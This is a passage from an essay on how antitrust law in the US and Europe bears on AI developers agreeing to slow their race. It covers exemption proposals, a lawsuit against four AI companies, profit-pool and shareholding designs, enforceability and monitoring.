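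Critics outside the government were at least as suspicious. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a ruse and proposed a way to structure safety talks until the federal government provided real leadership. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected anonymous answers from antitrust experts in November. Most of the experts opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, a description that fits the American carmakers' alleged agreement on smog equipment. Another thought that if AI endangers the public, the government should regulate it directly.

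The strongest argument against an exemption is probably that governments should regulate AI development directly instead. If developers may decide together how fast to go, they will choose the speed that suits them, while a regulator can also consider the public's losses. Direct regulation would also remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. Felstead agrees that a legal duty to stop at dangerous thresholds would be the cleanest solution, but considers it the least likely in the near term. He asks for only a narrow exemption, with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion.

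Both sides may also exaggerate how much the law forbids. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes give developers room for collective safety work. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were cooperating on safety in September without an antitrust exemption, though they weren't sharing money.

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (AP, September 21, 2026) reports the first major court test of the slowdown. The plaintiffs claim that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, harming their paying customers. To get far, they will need facts that point to an actual agreement. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behavior by competitors isn't enough, since each may have reached the same decision independently. A signed profit-sharing agreement would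 give future plaintiffs direct proof that the companies had an agreement, which is often the hardest proof to find.

The lawsuit also shows a limit of agency guidance. The Justice Department and the FTC could issue a statement telling companies what they intended to prosecute, but as Just Security points out, it wouldn't prevent private lawsuits or claims under state law. The two agencies issued a reassuring statement on cybersecurity in 2014, but Congress still had to pass an exemption the next year before companies felt safe.

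### Four designs compared

The table ranks four ways of sharing profits by their legal risk in the United States. No court has considered any of these designs for AI, so the ratings are judgments based on the cases above.

| Design | Legal risk | What would probably decide the case | Could the losers collect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare profit pool | High | Whether the court follows *Citizen Publishing* or *Safeway* | Probably not through a court |
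| A pool tied to joint safety research | Medium to high | Whether the research really needs the sharing | Only if the court accepts the connection |
| Shares in one another | Medium | The size of the stakes, their voting rights and their effect on competition | They would already own the shares |
| A scheme approved by statute | Low | Whether the companies kept to its terms | Yes, in American courts |

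A profit pool tied to research is legally safer when the shared profits are closer to what the research itself produces. But it is also less useful, because the profits that drive the race come mostly from the companies' commercial products. Shareholdings carry less legal risk than a pool on its own, mainly because companies hold shares in one another for many ordinary reasons and courts examine the actual effects of those shareholdings.

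Congress has approved pools before. In 1887 it banned railroads from pooling freight or earnings, which outlawed agreements like the Joint Executive Committee, but from 1920 it let them pool with a regulator's permission. The newspaper law and the airline pact worked in a similar way. An AI statute could cap the fraction of profits that companies may pool and require them to set prices separately and do a minimum amount of safety work. But it wouldn't protect them in Europe, where the Commission could still apply Article 101.

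### Why a stable agreement is easier to attack

The winner of the race could cite antitrust law as an excuse not to pay. American courts generally won't order a company to do what antitrust law forbids. In *Kelly v. Kosuga* (1959), the Supreme Court made a buyer pay for onions, even though the sale was connected with an alleged scheme to keep onions off the market, because the buyer was only paying a fair price for goods. But in *Kaiser Steel v. Mullins* (1982), the Court held that courts can't enforce a promise to pay if the promise itself is illegal. Payments from a profit pool look more like the second case, because the payment itself reduces competition. In Europe, an agreement that breaks Article 101 is automatically void.

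The winner would have much less reason to pay if no court would enforce the agreement. In the earlier example, where the winner owed $37.5 billion, the other developers would need to hold $32.5 billion of its assets to make it pay, compared with $25 billion if the agreement were enforceable. If they held none, they could expect a settlement of at most $5 billion, the value of the other business the winner would lose by refusing. Developers that foresaw this would slow down only as much as if they had pooled about 7% of the prize and payment were certain. With an enforceable agreement, the equivalent share would be 30% to 37%.

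If a court found the agreement illegal, developers' shares in each other would keep more of their value than a promise of cash. A court would normally order the owners to give up the shares, as the Supreme Court did with du Pont's stake in General Motors. Du Pont distributed most of those shares to its own shareholders. Developers that lost the race could likewise sell their shares in the winner or distribute them to their investors, and so keep most of the value. But the authorities might act before the race ended, and the developers would then lose the shared interest that gave them a reason to slow down.

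Monitoring creates a second conflict. Developers need regular figures on one another's sales, computing power and research to catch cheating, and penalties to deter it. Felstead makes the same point about a pause, arguing that the features that make it work (commitment, notification, verification and consequences for defection) also prove that an agreement exists. A loose understanding between chief executives might escape Section 1, but it would not reassure a developer worried that a rival might secretly race ahead.

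Antitrust law was also a problem for the cartels with the gentlest methods. The sugar refiners enforced their agreement through weekly meetings and hearings, and in 1936 the US Supreme Court condemned their commitment to stick to announced prices. Hiring an outsider to monitor members doesn't necessarily help. AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consulting firm that grew out of Fides, organized meetings and checked figures for makers of plastic additives. The European Commission fined it even though it had never sold any of the products, and the EU's highest court upheld the fines in 2015.

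Using an auditor who reports only whether each company has complied, as suggested earlier, would reduce the antitrust risk. Felstead considers a pause in which every company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and decides when work must stop. He finds this easier to defend than a direct agreement among the companies. But one company's failed test would still stop another company's work, so a court could treat the separate contracts as a single arrangement among the companies.

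A statute could solve both problems by making the payments enforceable and the monitoring lawful. The developers could sign now and make their agreement conditional on Congress's approval, but until then nobody would owe anything or have a reason to slow down. Strong developers would also learn more about their position while they waited, and might withdraw. Congress passed the cybersecurity exemption 20 months after the agencies issued their statement, which is longer than the 18 months that the most dangerous part of the race lasts in Gan's main scenario.
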